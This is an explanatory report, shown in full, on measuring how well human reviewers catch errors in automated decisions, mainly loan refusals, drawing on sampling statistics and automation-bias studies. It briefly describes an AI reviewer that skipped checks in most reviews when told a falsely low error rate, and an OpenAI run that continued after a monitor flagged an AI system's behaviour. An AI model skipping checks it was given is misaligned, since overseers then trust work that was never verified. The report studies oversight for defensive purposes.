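| Developers' understanding (Bodkin and colleagues) | 25% | 100% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| Developers' understanding (Bodkin and colleagues) | 10% | 100% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| Developers' understanding (Bodkin and colleagues) | 5% | 100% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
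| The lender's decisions | 2% | 50% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| The lender's decisions | 0.1% | 50% | 1,386 | 4,605 | 9,209 |

Seventeen audits every three months are a modest burden, but they are enough only if 25 per cent of the work would fail. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching an error that occurs in 0.1 per cent of cases, the contractor would have to read for almost four years. Bodkin and colleagues accept that when failures are less common, auditors who want to find problems early need to look for signs of risk instead of choosing work at random.

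### What a month without errors proves

If the contractor checks n random cases in a month and all of them are correct, the lender can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, but it can't conclude that the system made no errors. This statistical shortcut is called the rule of three. If the error rate is p, the probability that all n cases are correct is (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives a p very close to 3/n when n is large.

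If a reviewer who catches every error finds none in 208 logs, the error rate could still be about 1.4 per cent, or nearly 290 wrong decisions a month. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, that figure doubles to about 2.9 per cent, or more than 570 wrong decisions a month. The system in the example makes 400 wrong decisions a month, and a reviewer who notices half of the errors would still find none in about one month out of eight.

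Months in which the reviewer finds no errors can be pooled, but only while the system stays the same. To show that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent, a reviewer who catches every error would need to read about 3,000 logs without finding one, which would take this contractor more than 14 months. A reviewer who catches half of the errors would need twice as long. A lender that updates its model every few months would never review enough logs from a single version to show this.

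### Choosing which logs to read

A random sample contains few cases from small groups. Suppose that 2 per cent of applicants are paid weekly and that the system gets 20 per cent of their cases wrong. The contractor will read about four of their logs in a month, and her chance of catching at least one error is about 35 per cent. Even if a perfect reviewer found no errors in those four logs, the group's error rate could still be above 50 per cent.

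Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the decisions into groups and taking a set number at random from each. If the contractor read 50 logs from weekly-paid applicants and 158 from everyone else, her chance of catching an error in the small group would rise above 99 per cent. To estimate the overall error rate, the lender would have to weight each group's error rate by its share of all decisions, because the weekly-paid would make up 24 per cent of the sample but only 2 per cent of applicants. The method works only for groups that the lender has thought of and can identify, so a lender that is not allowed to record race cannot easily stratify by it.

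In risk-based sampling, the reviewer starts with the decisions most likely to be wrong. If a risk score could pick out 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 10 per cent, the contractor would catch about 10 errors a month instead of 2. But the lender could no longer use her reviews to estimate the overall error rate, because they would provide little information about the other 19,000 decisions. She would also rarely see a kind of error that occurs mainly in decisions with low risk scores. If she split her time equally between the risky decisions and a random sample, she would catch about five errors in the first group and one in the second. The random sample would still allow a rough estimate of the overall error rate. If she found no errors in it, that rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent.

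The US food-benefit programme SNAP already uses both methods. Each month, state auditors investigate a random sample of households in detail and re-interview them, and the government uses the results to calculate the share of benefits each state overpays or underpays. Some states also have experienced staff double-check selected cases before paying. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more must pay part of the cost of benefits, so they have a strong reason to choose carefully which cases to double-check.

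Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways of choosing what reviewers check, using errors that auditors found in 2024. In the first, a statistical model trained on earlier years ranked cases by risk, and reviewers searched parts of each file, such as earned income. Searching each part took 10 minutes and had a 50 per cent chance of correcting any error there. In the second, an AI tool read every file and flagged discrepancies. Checking a flag took 5 minutes and corrected a real error 80 per cent of the time. The third combined both methods. Reviewers checked the flags in order of risk, then searched the unflagged cases.

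Of the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that started at 6 per cent or more, the combined method brought 26 below the threshold, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time.

Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions that a flag takes half as long to check and leads to more corrections. Chohlas-Wood generated the flags from the auditors' findings rather than with a real AI tool, assuming that a tool would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file and that 80 per cent of its flags would be right. Varying the assumptions one at a time did not change the main result, and the combined method stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions. The results for AI flags alone were much less stable, ranging from success in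 14 jurisdictions to success in all 27, depending on which kinds of error the tool could detect. The costs exclude building the tool, and the simulation did not measure whether the checks would delay payments to households.

Under the same assumptions, and if every error were visible in the file, the tool would flag 320 of the lender's 400 wrong decisions and raise 80 false alarms. The contractor could check all 400 flags in her 2,080 minutes and would correct about 256 errors a month, rather than two. But this requires a tool that raises false alarms on only 0.4 per cent of correct decisions, which is a demanding standard. A lender with such a tool should also run it before sending refusals, as in the SNAP simulation, where reviewers corrected mistakes before anyone received the wrong payment.

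### Measuring the catch rate

All these calculations depend on the catch rate, which the lender can't find in the logs. An error that the contractor missed looks the same there as a correct decision that she confirmed. One way to measure the catch rate is to add decisions known to be wrong to her queue without telling her which they are. If she catches 30 out of 50, her estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 72 per cent. Because of that uncertainty, the highest plausible error rate after a clean month could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.1 per cent.

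Reading fifty seeded logs would take her more than eight hours, nearly a quarter of her hours for the month. About a quarter of the logs she reads would also contain errors, instead of the usual 2 per cent, which would probably make her more alert than usual and inflate her score. Seeding ten logs a month for five months would distort her work less.

Many airports test their X-ray screeners in this way. Software projects a stored image of a gun or bomb onto the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88 per cent at one European airport. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 of the images. After adjusting for the high share of missed images in that sample, they found that 34 per cent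 looked unrealistic. Some objects appeared to pass through other items in the bag or lay at an odd angle, and others were where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to recognise these images may score well but be worse at finding real weapons.

Undercover tests at American airports produced much worse results. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported that investigators posing as passengers got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. Two years later, a source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that a failure rate of 80 per cent was "in the ballpark". These figures aren't directly comparable with the 88 per cent, because the undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint, including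 its equipment and procedures, while the projected images tested only the person at the X-ray screen. Similarly, a contractor's good score on seeded logs would not show that the lender's whole process works.

An organisation that tests itself may also get flattering results. Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, told the US Senate that the Transportation Security Administration's own covert tests had probably overstated its screeners' performance, because an independent contractor's tests had given different results. The report behind her testimony, also titled *Aviation Security* and published by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the results airports submitted from the projected images were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014. The lender should therefore have someone other than the log review's manager choose the seeded errors and score the answers.

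Seeding can also change how a reviewer works. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10 per cent of the displays contained a T. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained one and showed them the answer afterwards. When there were two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared more often in the extra displays. If the lender seeded only misread incomes, the contractor might get better at spotting those but not other errors. Looking for a letter is much simpler than reading a loan file, so the size of the effect might differ.

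Refusals that the lender has already reversed on appeal would make more realistic seeded errors than invented ones, because the system made those mistakes itself. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing how often a reviewer misses a system's own errors and errors from an independent source. A reviewer who misses more of the system's own errors may share its blind spots. The lender could make this comparison by mixing reversed refusals with errors written by an experienced underwriter.

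Some AI companies now have outsiders test their automated monitors with deliberately planted failures. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They recommend measuring the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the reviewers miss, and note that American clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results are known only to the regulator. They also warn that such tests probably overstate detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

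In a blind second review, a second person reads the same logs without seeing the first reviewer's answers, which lets the lender estimate the first reviewer's catch rate without inventing errors. If the second reviewer finds 25 errors and the first had caught 15 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 60 per cent. But the contractor's monthly sample contains only about four errors, so a second reviewer with the same catch rate would need about a year to find 25, and would work as many hours as the first.

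The method also assumes that the two people miss different errors. If half of the errors are obvious and the other half don't show in the log, both reviewers will catch the same obvious ones, and the estimated catch rate will be 100 per cent when the true figure is 50. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on difficult cases. A second reviewer who has the original payslips would be a better check than one who reads the same summary as the first.

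Deployers can also track errors that come to light later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording, for each defect in AI-written research output, whether anyone had reviewed the output and whether the defect was found during the review or afterwards. The lender could do the same for decisions reversed on appeal, but the contractor reads only 1 per cent of decisions, so about 4,800 appeals would have to succeed before 50 of them concerned a log she had read. The lender would learn her catch rate much sooner by putting the reversed decisions into her queue.

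### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

An override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes, equals ps plus the share of all decisions that she changes wrongly. Each of these very different situations would produce about two overrides in 208 logs:

| Error rate | Catch rate | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Wrong system decisions left standing each month |
|---|---|---|---|
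| 1% | 100% | None | 198 |
| 2% | 50% | None | 398 |
| 20% | 5% | None | 3,998 |
| 0% | Not applicable | 1% | None, but the reviewer adds about two |

Ghanem suggests comparing the override rate with a separate measurement of the system's error rate. By that standard, someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not really reviewing it. The comparison is a useful warning sign only when it covers enough logs. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, even a perfect reviewer would find nothing to override in about four months out of five.

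### The cost of delay

Some harm has usually happened before a reviewer finds a problem in the logs. Each wrong decision has about a 1 per cent chance of being in the contractor's sample, and if it is, she has a 50 per cent chance of noticing it. On average, about 192 people will therefore have received a wrong decision by the time she catches the first. The error rate affects only how long this takes, which is about two weeks at 2 per cent and nearly ten months at 0.1 per cent.

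If the harm is reversible, the lender can search its records for similar cases and reopen them, and the early victims lose only time. If they have already lost the house they wanted to buy, the discovery helps only later applicants. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor in deciding how much a system may do without approval, and would require a person to approve serious, irreversible actions in advance.

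More hours do not necessarily shorten the delay. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into the time before a monitor flags a problem, the time before a person looks at the flag, and the time before someone fixes the problem. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an AI system's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the lender's contractor worked all eight hours on Tuesday, she would open the logs in her sample an average of three and a half days after they were recorded. Splitting the same hours between two evenly spaced evenings would halve that average at no extra cost, though the lender would still have to act on what she found.

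### When a check is worth the time

Below some error rate, checking costs more money than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who receives a draft from an AI system and decides in advance how long to check it. The worker aims to minimise the total time that everyone spends, including time lost later to missed errors. The model assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that repairing it leaves the draft sound. The chance of finding an error within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time to find one.

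Suppose an error takes up R minutes if the worker catches it and c minutes if the worker misses it. Checking then saves time only when the error rate is above κ/(c − R), where κ is the average search time. If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 10 hours, the threshold is about 0.85 per cent. Above the threshold, a worker who knows the error rate checks a better system less, so the error rate after checking is the same 0.85 per cent however good the system is. To show that a system is good enough to leave unchecked, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

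The contractor's 50 per cent catch rate in 10 minutes corresponds to an average search time of 14.4 minutes. With Lijo's other figures, the threshold for the lender would be about 2.4 per cent, slightly above its error rate of 2 per cent, so reading the logs would not quite be worthwhile. The threshold rises steeply if most of the harm has already happened by the time she opens a log, because catching the error then prevents little of it. But Lijo's model includes only the benefit of correcting the draft under review. If one caught error led the lender to repair a fault that was producing 80 wrong decisions a month, it could justify many hours of reading.

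The lender can use the same detection curve to judge whether she should read faster. At 5 minutes a log, she would notice only 29 per cent of errors, but she would read twice as many logs and catch about 2.4 errors a month instead of 2.1. But if she spent the first three minutes of each review opening the file and finding the documents, she would catch only about 1.5 a month at the faster pace. The lender could find out which estimate is right by seeding errors and comparing how many she catches at each speed.

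Lijo's model also estimates the time lost by trusting a system too much. With the original figures, and a system that is wrong more than 8.5 per cent of the time, a worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its real value saves about 12 minutes per draft but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes once others have dealt with the missed errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial figures in drafts, 30 per cent of which contained an error. No errors got through when the reviewer's instructions gave the true rate. When they gave a rate of 3 per cent, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer was a single AI model with the trade-offs written into its instructions, so the test does not show how a person would respond to the same false reassurance.

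## What experiments show about people checking AI decisions

The calculations for the lender assumed that its contractor notices half of the errors she reads. Experimenters can measure this share because they know in advance which answers are wrong. In most of their experiments, participants see an AI system's answer and then make the decision themselves, whereas the contractor reads decisions that have already taken effect. But both the participants and the contractor have to spot wrong answers that look much like the right ones.

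### Accepting wrong answers

Some of the clearest measurements of automation bias come from studies of radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

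In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers rated 20 brain scans for signs of an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks pointed to harmless features. The table shows both sets of results by the readers' experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI suggestion wrong | Harmless scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Harmless scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
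|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they are measured against scores that right suggestions likely raised. Experience helped in both experiments. False marks did not sway the very experienced readers of brain scans at all, although each percentage in the last two columns comes from only 30 ratings. These results give a lender some reason to prefer a former underwriter to someone who has only learned the review screen.

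In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool had failed to mark 14 of the cancers. The median reader found 71 per cent of these cancers unaided but only 39 per cent with the tool, so the readers' long experience did not prevent the decline.

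However, the readers did not always follow the tool's marks. On 14 cases without cancer where it marked something, their share of correct answers rose from 21 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked as suspicious without AI. Only two did so with the tool, even though it put three marks on the image, none with a suspicion score above 35 per cent. The readers may have taken a low score, or no mark at all, as reassurance.

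A contractor who uses AI flags to choose where to look could make the same mistake with unflagged files. The SNAP simulation assumed that people search unflagged files as well as any others, but Taib's results suggest they may search less well after a tool has found nothing.

The same experiment tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the tool had missed, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a small change compared with the fall in detections. The timestamps that Colorado's August draft would require might therefore not reveal a reviewer who looks at each file for a normal time but trusts the AI's answer.

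Physicians reading written cases made similar mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

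This task is closer to reading a loan file than looking at X-rays is, because the physicians had to reason about written evidence. They had 12.5 minutes per case, slightly more than the contractor's 10, so a contractor with enough time for each log could still defer to the system.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is closer to log review in another respect, because its participants judged finished work. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a "silent defect" that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and were still highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

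A misread income in the lender's log is a silent defect, because every field is filled in and "debt-to-income ratio too high" follows from the wrong figure. The contractor could check the division, find it correct and confidently press "agree".

### Harsh decisions and unfair ones

The contractor's original queue contained only refusals, and people may be especially reluctant to correct an AI system when it has been too strict. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review one student exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out that the exercise deserved 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the grade.

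When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague gave a new grade that was on average 1.4 points away from the fair one. Those who believed it came from AI were about 0.3 points, or 22 per cent, further away. When the grade was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

Whether the grade was attributed to an AI or a colleague mattered less than how much of the error teachers left in place either way. The original grade was three points too low, and the teachers could see which answers were right, but they still left almost half of the error in place when told that a colleague had assigned the grade. A lender that replaced its AI system with junior underwriters would therefore still need to worry about reviewers deferring to them.

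Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect to the teachers' belief in the AI's ability. This explanation is shaky, because teachers on average rated the human grader as more able than the AI, and they gave these ratings after grading the exercise themselves. As in log review, the teachers saw an existing decision along with the evidence for it. But the experiment was an online survey with one exercise per teacher, the reward was a €0.50 charity donation, and no real student's grade depended on the answer.

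Another experiment tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either discriminatory or designed to be fair. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), they were equally likely to follow either system's recommendations, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

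These professionals decided individual cases with the system's advice, so they had more influence than a log reader has. A single case may not reveal a pattern of discrimination, as with the loan pricing that Coots and colleagues studied, so those who followed the discriminatory system were not necessarily careless. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, changing the system reduced gender bias, but having people oversee it did not. This suggests that a lender should test its aggregate data for discrimination instead of asking its contractor to look out for it.

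### Ignoring good advice

People can also give an AI system's predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists did this, and that giving them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions and their own information as statistically independent, although the two overlap. If a doctor and an AI system have both reacted to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be.

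The radiologists did perform better when they had information about the patient's context. This gives the lender another reason to show the contractor payslips and bank statements before showing her a second score.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 74 studies that compared people, AI systems, and the two together. According to MIT Sloan's summary, *Humans and AI* (2024), the combination often did worse in decision tasks than the better of the two alone. Creative tasks were more promising. Outperforming the better of the two is a demanding standard for oversight, since a reviewer can make a system safer without meeting it. But if the system performs better than the reviewer, her changes to its decisions may add more errors than they remove.

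*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) builds on that analysis. It notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements reliably outperforms either alone, but the results are much less predictable when people see the AI's output. It argues that researchers have neglected whether people learn from working with these systems, which may depend on the feedback they get. The lender's contractor gets very little feedback, because nobody tells her which of her "agree" clicks were mistakes.

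### Missing rare errors

Even people who distrust a system may miss its errors if they rarely encounter one. In a simulated baggage search in 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

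Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern in radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. Even then, only about 1 per cent of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the images showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

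The settings differed in more than rarity, because the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment and that no patient depended on it. Evans and colleagues thought motivation was unlikely to explain the result, since people would presumably try harder with real patients. The hospital work resembled log review in that radiologists read the images in batches, hours or days after they were taken, but they were looking for cancers rather than another decision-maker's errors.

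A similar difference would change the lender's estimate of its error rate. Suppose the contractor found 88 per cent of errors in a test where half of the files were wrong. If she then found no errors in 208 logs over a month, the error rate would seem to be below about 1.6 per cent. But if she found only 70 per cent of errors in her normal queue, the upper limit would be about 2.1 per cent.

People are also more likely to miss things that appear rarely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which people searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A contractor who regularly finds misread incomes may still miss a rare error, such as an application that the system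 attached to the wrong person.

A second reviewer may not help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, and majority votes among seven students missed a larger share.

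If three reviewers judge independently and each has a chance p of catching an error, the chance that at least two catch it is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is less than p whenever p is below one half. For example, three reviewers who each catch 40 per cent of errors would catch only about 35 per cent by majority vote. If the lender instead investigated every file that any reviewer disputed, it would catch about 78 per cent. But if each reviewer wrongly disputed 2 per cent of correct decisions, the lender would also have to investigate almost 6 per cent of correct decisions. In practice, investigating every disputed file would catch fewer additional errors than this, because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult ones.

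### Attention and time per case

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the answer affects how a lender should schedule its reviews. One explanation is that people who seldom find a target come to expect none, so they demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. Another is that their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. They attribute most of the misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

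Splitting the contractor's eight hours between two evenings could shorten the delay and, if she misses errors mainly because her attention fades, improve her catch rate. She will miss rare errors even when fresh if the main problem is that she doesn't expect to find any. The laboratory session in the mammography study gives some support to the second explanation. The radiologists read 100 cases over about three hours and still missed fewer cancers than in their daily work. But frequent cancers may have kept them alert, so the session doesn't show how well they would have done after three hours of almost entirely normal images.

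More time per case does not necessarily help either. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect. In another, software showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but they searched no more thoroughly. The lender could use Lijo's detection curve to decide how fast its contractor should read, but the curve is based on the assumption that every extra minute gives her another chance to find the error. That is only true if she uses the minute to look for something new, such as by comparing the stated income with a payslip.

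Extra material in a file also takes time to read. According to AuntMinnie, the NHS readers typically took 34 seconds on a mammogram with four or more AI marks, 36 per cent longer than the 25 seconds they took on one with none, although images with many marks may also be harder to read. If flags added a third to the time a contractor spent on each log, she could read a quarter fewer logs in the same hours.

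Time pressure probably makes people check less. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said that they put finishing the task first when they were in a hurry. One said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Because these are self-reports, a lender can't use them to estimate how many errors its contractor would miss in her last hour compared with her first. It could measure this by planting known errors in the logs she reviews in both hours.

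### What improves a reviewer's performance

An obvious remedy for deference is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. Taib's readers found far more of the 14 cancers when they had no AI output to rely on, and combining separately formed human and AI judgements works well statistically. Dissanayake and colleagues mention related methods, cognitive forcing functions, which make people think about a problem before or while they receive AI help. None of this directly tests the remedy in log review. If the queue contains only refusals, hiding the outcome achieves nothing, because the contractor already knows it. To judge independently, she would need a mixture of approvals and refusals, and documents other than the system's own summary.

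Another popular proposal is to have AI systems explain their decisions better. In the Greek experiment, how well teachers thought they understood the AI grader's reasoning did not account for their deference to its harsh grades. This is weak evidence against explanations, because the researchers did not vary what the AI explained. Explanations could also do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) raises the concern that fluent, assured text may make an AI system's answer seem more certain than is justified, but found no study that had tested this directly. The contractor may likewise find "debt-to-income ratio too high" convincing because it sounds assured.

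General training in AI is not enough to protect people from wrong AI recommendations. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores considerably. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Familiarity with technology may not help either. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had its clearest effect on those who rated their own technological skills highly, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

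The evidence for practice with known errors is stronger, at least for rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tested seven changes, and only one improved the detection of rare targets. That change added short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found the same benefit in their letter searches, without a significant rise in false alarms. Their participants completed 50 extra displays for every 250 real ones, and took about 8 per cent longer to decide that a real display contained no target.

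A further experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that the feedback matters less than the impression that targets are common. A lender would have to keep planting errors to maintain that impression, which may not be the best use of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each image.

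Epping and colleagues tested feedback on a commercial platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. They recruited 290 people to look for cancerous blood cells, which appeared in 20 per cent of the unlabelled images. A third of all the images had known answers, and people learned after each of these whether they had been right. When 20 per cent of the known images also showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells. Raising that share to 50 per cent reduced misses but increased false alarms.

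The best result came from asking people for a probability instead of yes or no, averaging nine people's answers, and then statistically correcting for their tendency to guess too low. When cancerous cells made up their natural 20 per cent of the feedback, this reduced misses to about 9 per cent and false alarms to about 3 per cent. Combining yes-or-no answers from nine people had left 28 per cent of the cancerous cells undetected. But correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to around 60 per cent, so the method depended on having many people label the same image. A lender with one contractor could still ask her how likely each decision is to be wrong, and have someone with access to the original documents check those she rates most likely to be wrong.

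Several other remedies worked at first and then proved disappointing:

- Giving people a chance to correct their last answer removed the low-prevalence effect in an early experiment. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* notes that later studies found only a marginal benefit when the task was difficult.
- Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present, also removed the effect. Becker and colleagues report that it returned when a later experiment asked people to decide whether the item they had picked really was a target.
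- Having two people search has reduced the effect in some experiments but not in others.

Accountability has also had mixed results. Filming people while they searched improved their detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. But being watched is only a small part of accountability. A reviewer who must explain her decisions to a manager may be more careful, or she may agree with the system because that seems easiest to defend.

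AI systems can also help people check other AI systems. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating. Three AI models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

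The trial did not test the benchmark figure and the case ratings separately, and it tested scores, not written critiques. Physicians can also defer to the ratings. If all three models miss an error, a green light may make the physician less likely to look for it, much as a missing mark seems to have reassured the mammogram readers. The lender could use such ratings for routine log review, but Colorado's August draft would apparently prohibit them in reviews requested by applicants.

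### From one session to months of review

Most of these experiments included far more errors than a deployer would tolerate. Every grade shown to the Greek teachers was wrong, as were half of the recommendations shown to the physicians given flawed advice and 12 of the last 40 suggestions shown to the radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment. People who see many errors may become suspicious, so the results could understate how much a contractor would defer to a system that is right 98% of the time. Experimenters also often choose errors that are hard to ignore or easy to score, while a deployed system's errors may be easier to miss and harder to score. The mammography experiment used a simulated AI system, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so it measured how radiologists react to supposed AI advice rather than how they work with a particular product.

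People also have more time to develop trust in a system at work than in an experiment. The 2023 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, while the lender's contractor reads about 200 logs every month. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked a system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. A visible failure could make people pay attention again, but the interviews did not show for how long.

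A reviewer could also get better over months of work. She might learn that the system makes more mistakes on applicants with weekly pay, overseas employers or two jobs, and start looking for these cases. She would need someone to tell her how the decisions she disputed turned out, and her knowledge might become outdated when the lender changed the model. A one-afternoon experiment cannot show whether such learning outweighs boredom and growing trust in the system.

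The experiments with radiologists, physicians and teachers also scored each case separately. Participants did not have to notice that several errors had a common cause, convince a manager that the system needed repair, or keep reporting problems after a manager ignored them. A contractor could therefore perform well on every task described here and still fail to uncover a fault in the lender's system.

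The mammography study by Evans and colleagues is the main exception to the short time span, because it measured detection over nine months of normal work. Each radiologist saw only about eight of the planted cases in that time, which was enough to estimate the miss rate of the whole practice but too few to show whether any one radiologist got better or worse.

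## What records of human review in working systems show

Deployers have years of records on real reviewers, whereas most experiments last an afternoon. But a deployer seldom knows which decisions were wrong, so its records mostly show how fast reviewers worked, how often they changed a result and how many appeals succeeded. In the best-documented cases, reviewers acted before the decision took effect, which gave them more power than the lender's contractor has.

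### Cigna's batches of denials

In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the health insurer Cigna refused to pay for some routine tests. Cigna's software, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the billed test necessary. Cigna pays automatically if it is, and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims and sign denials. According to internal documents, these doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

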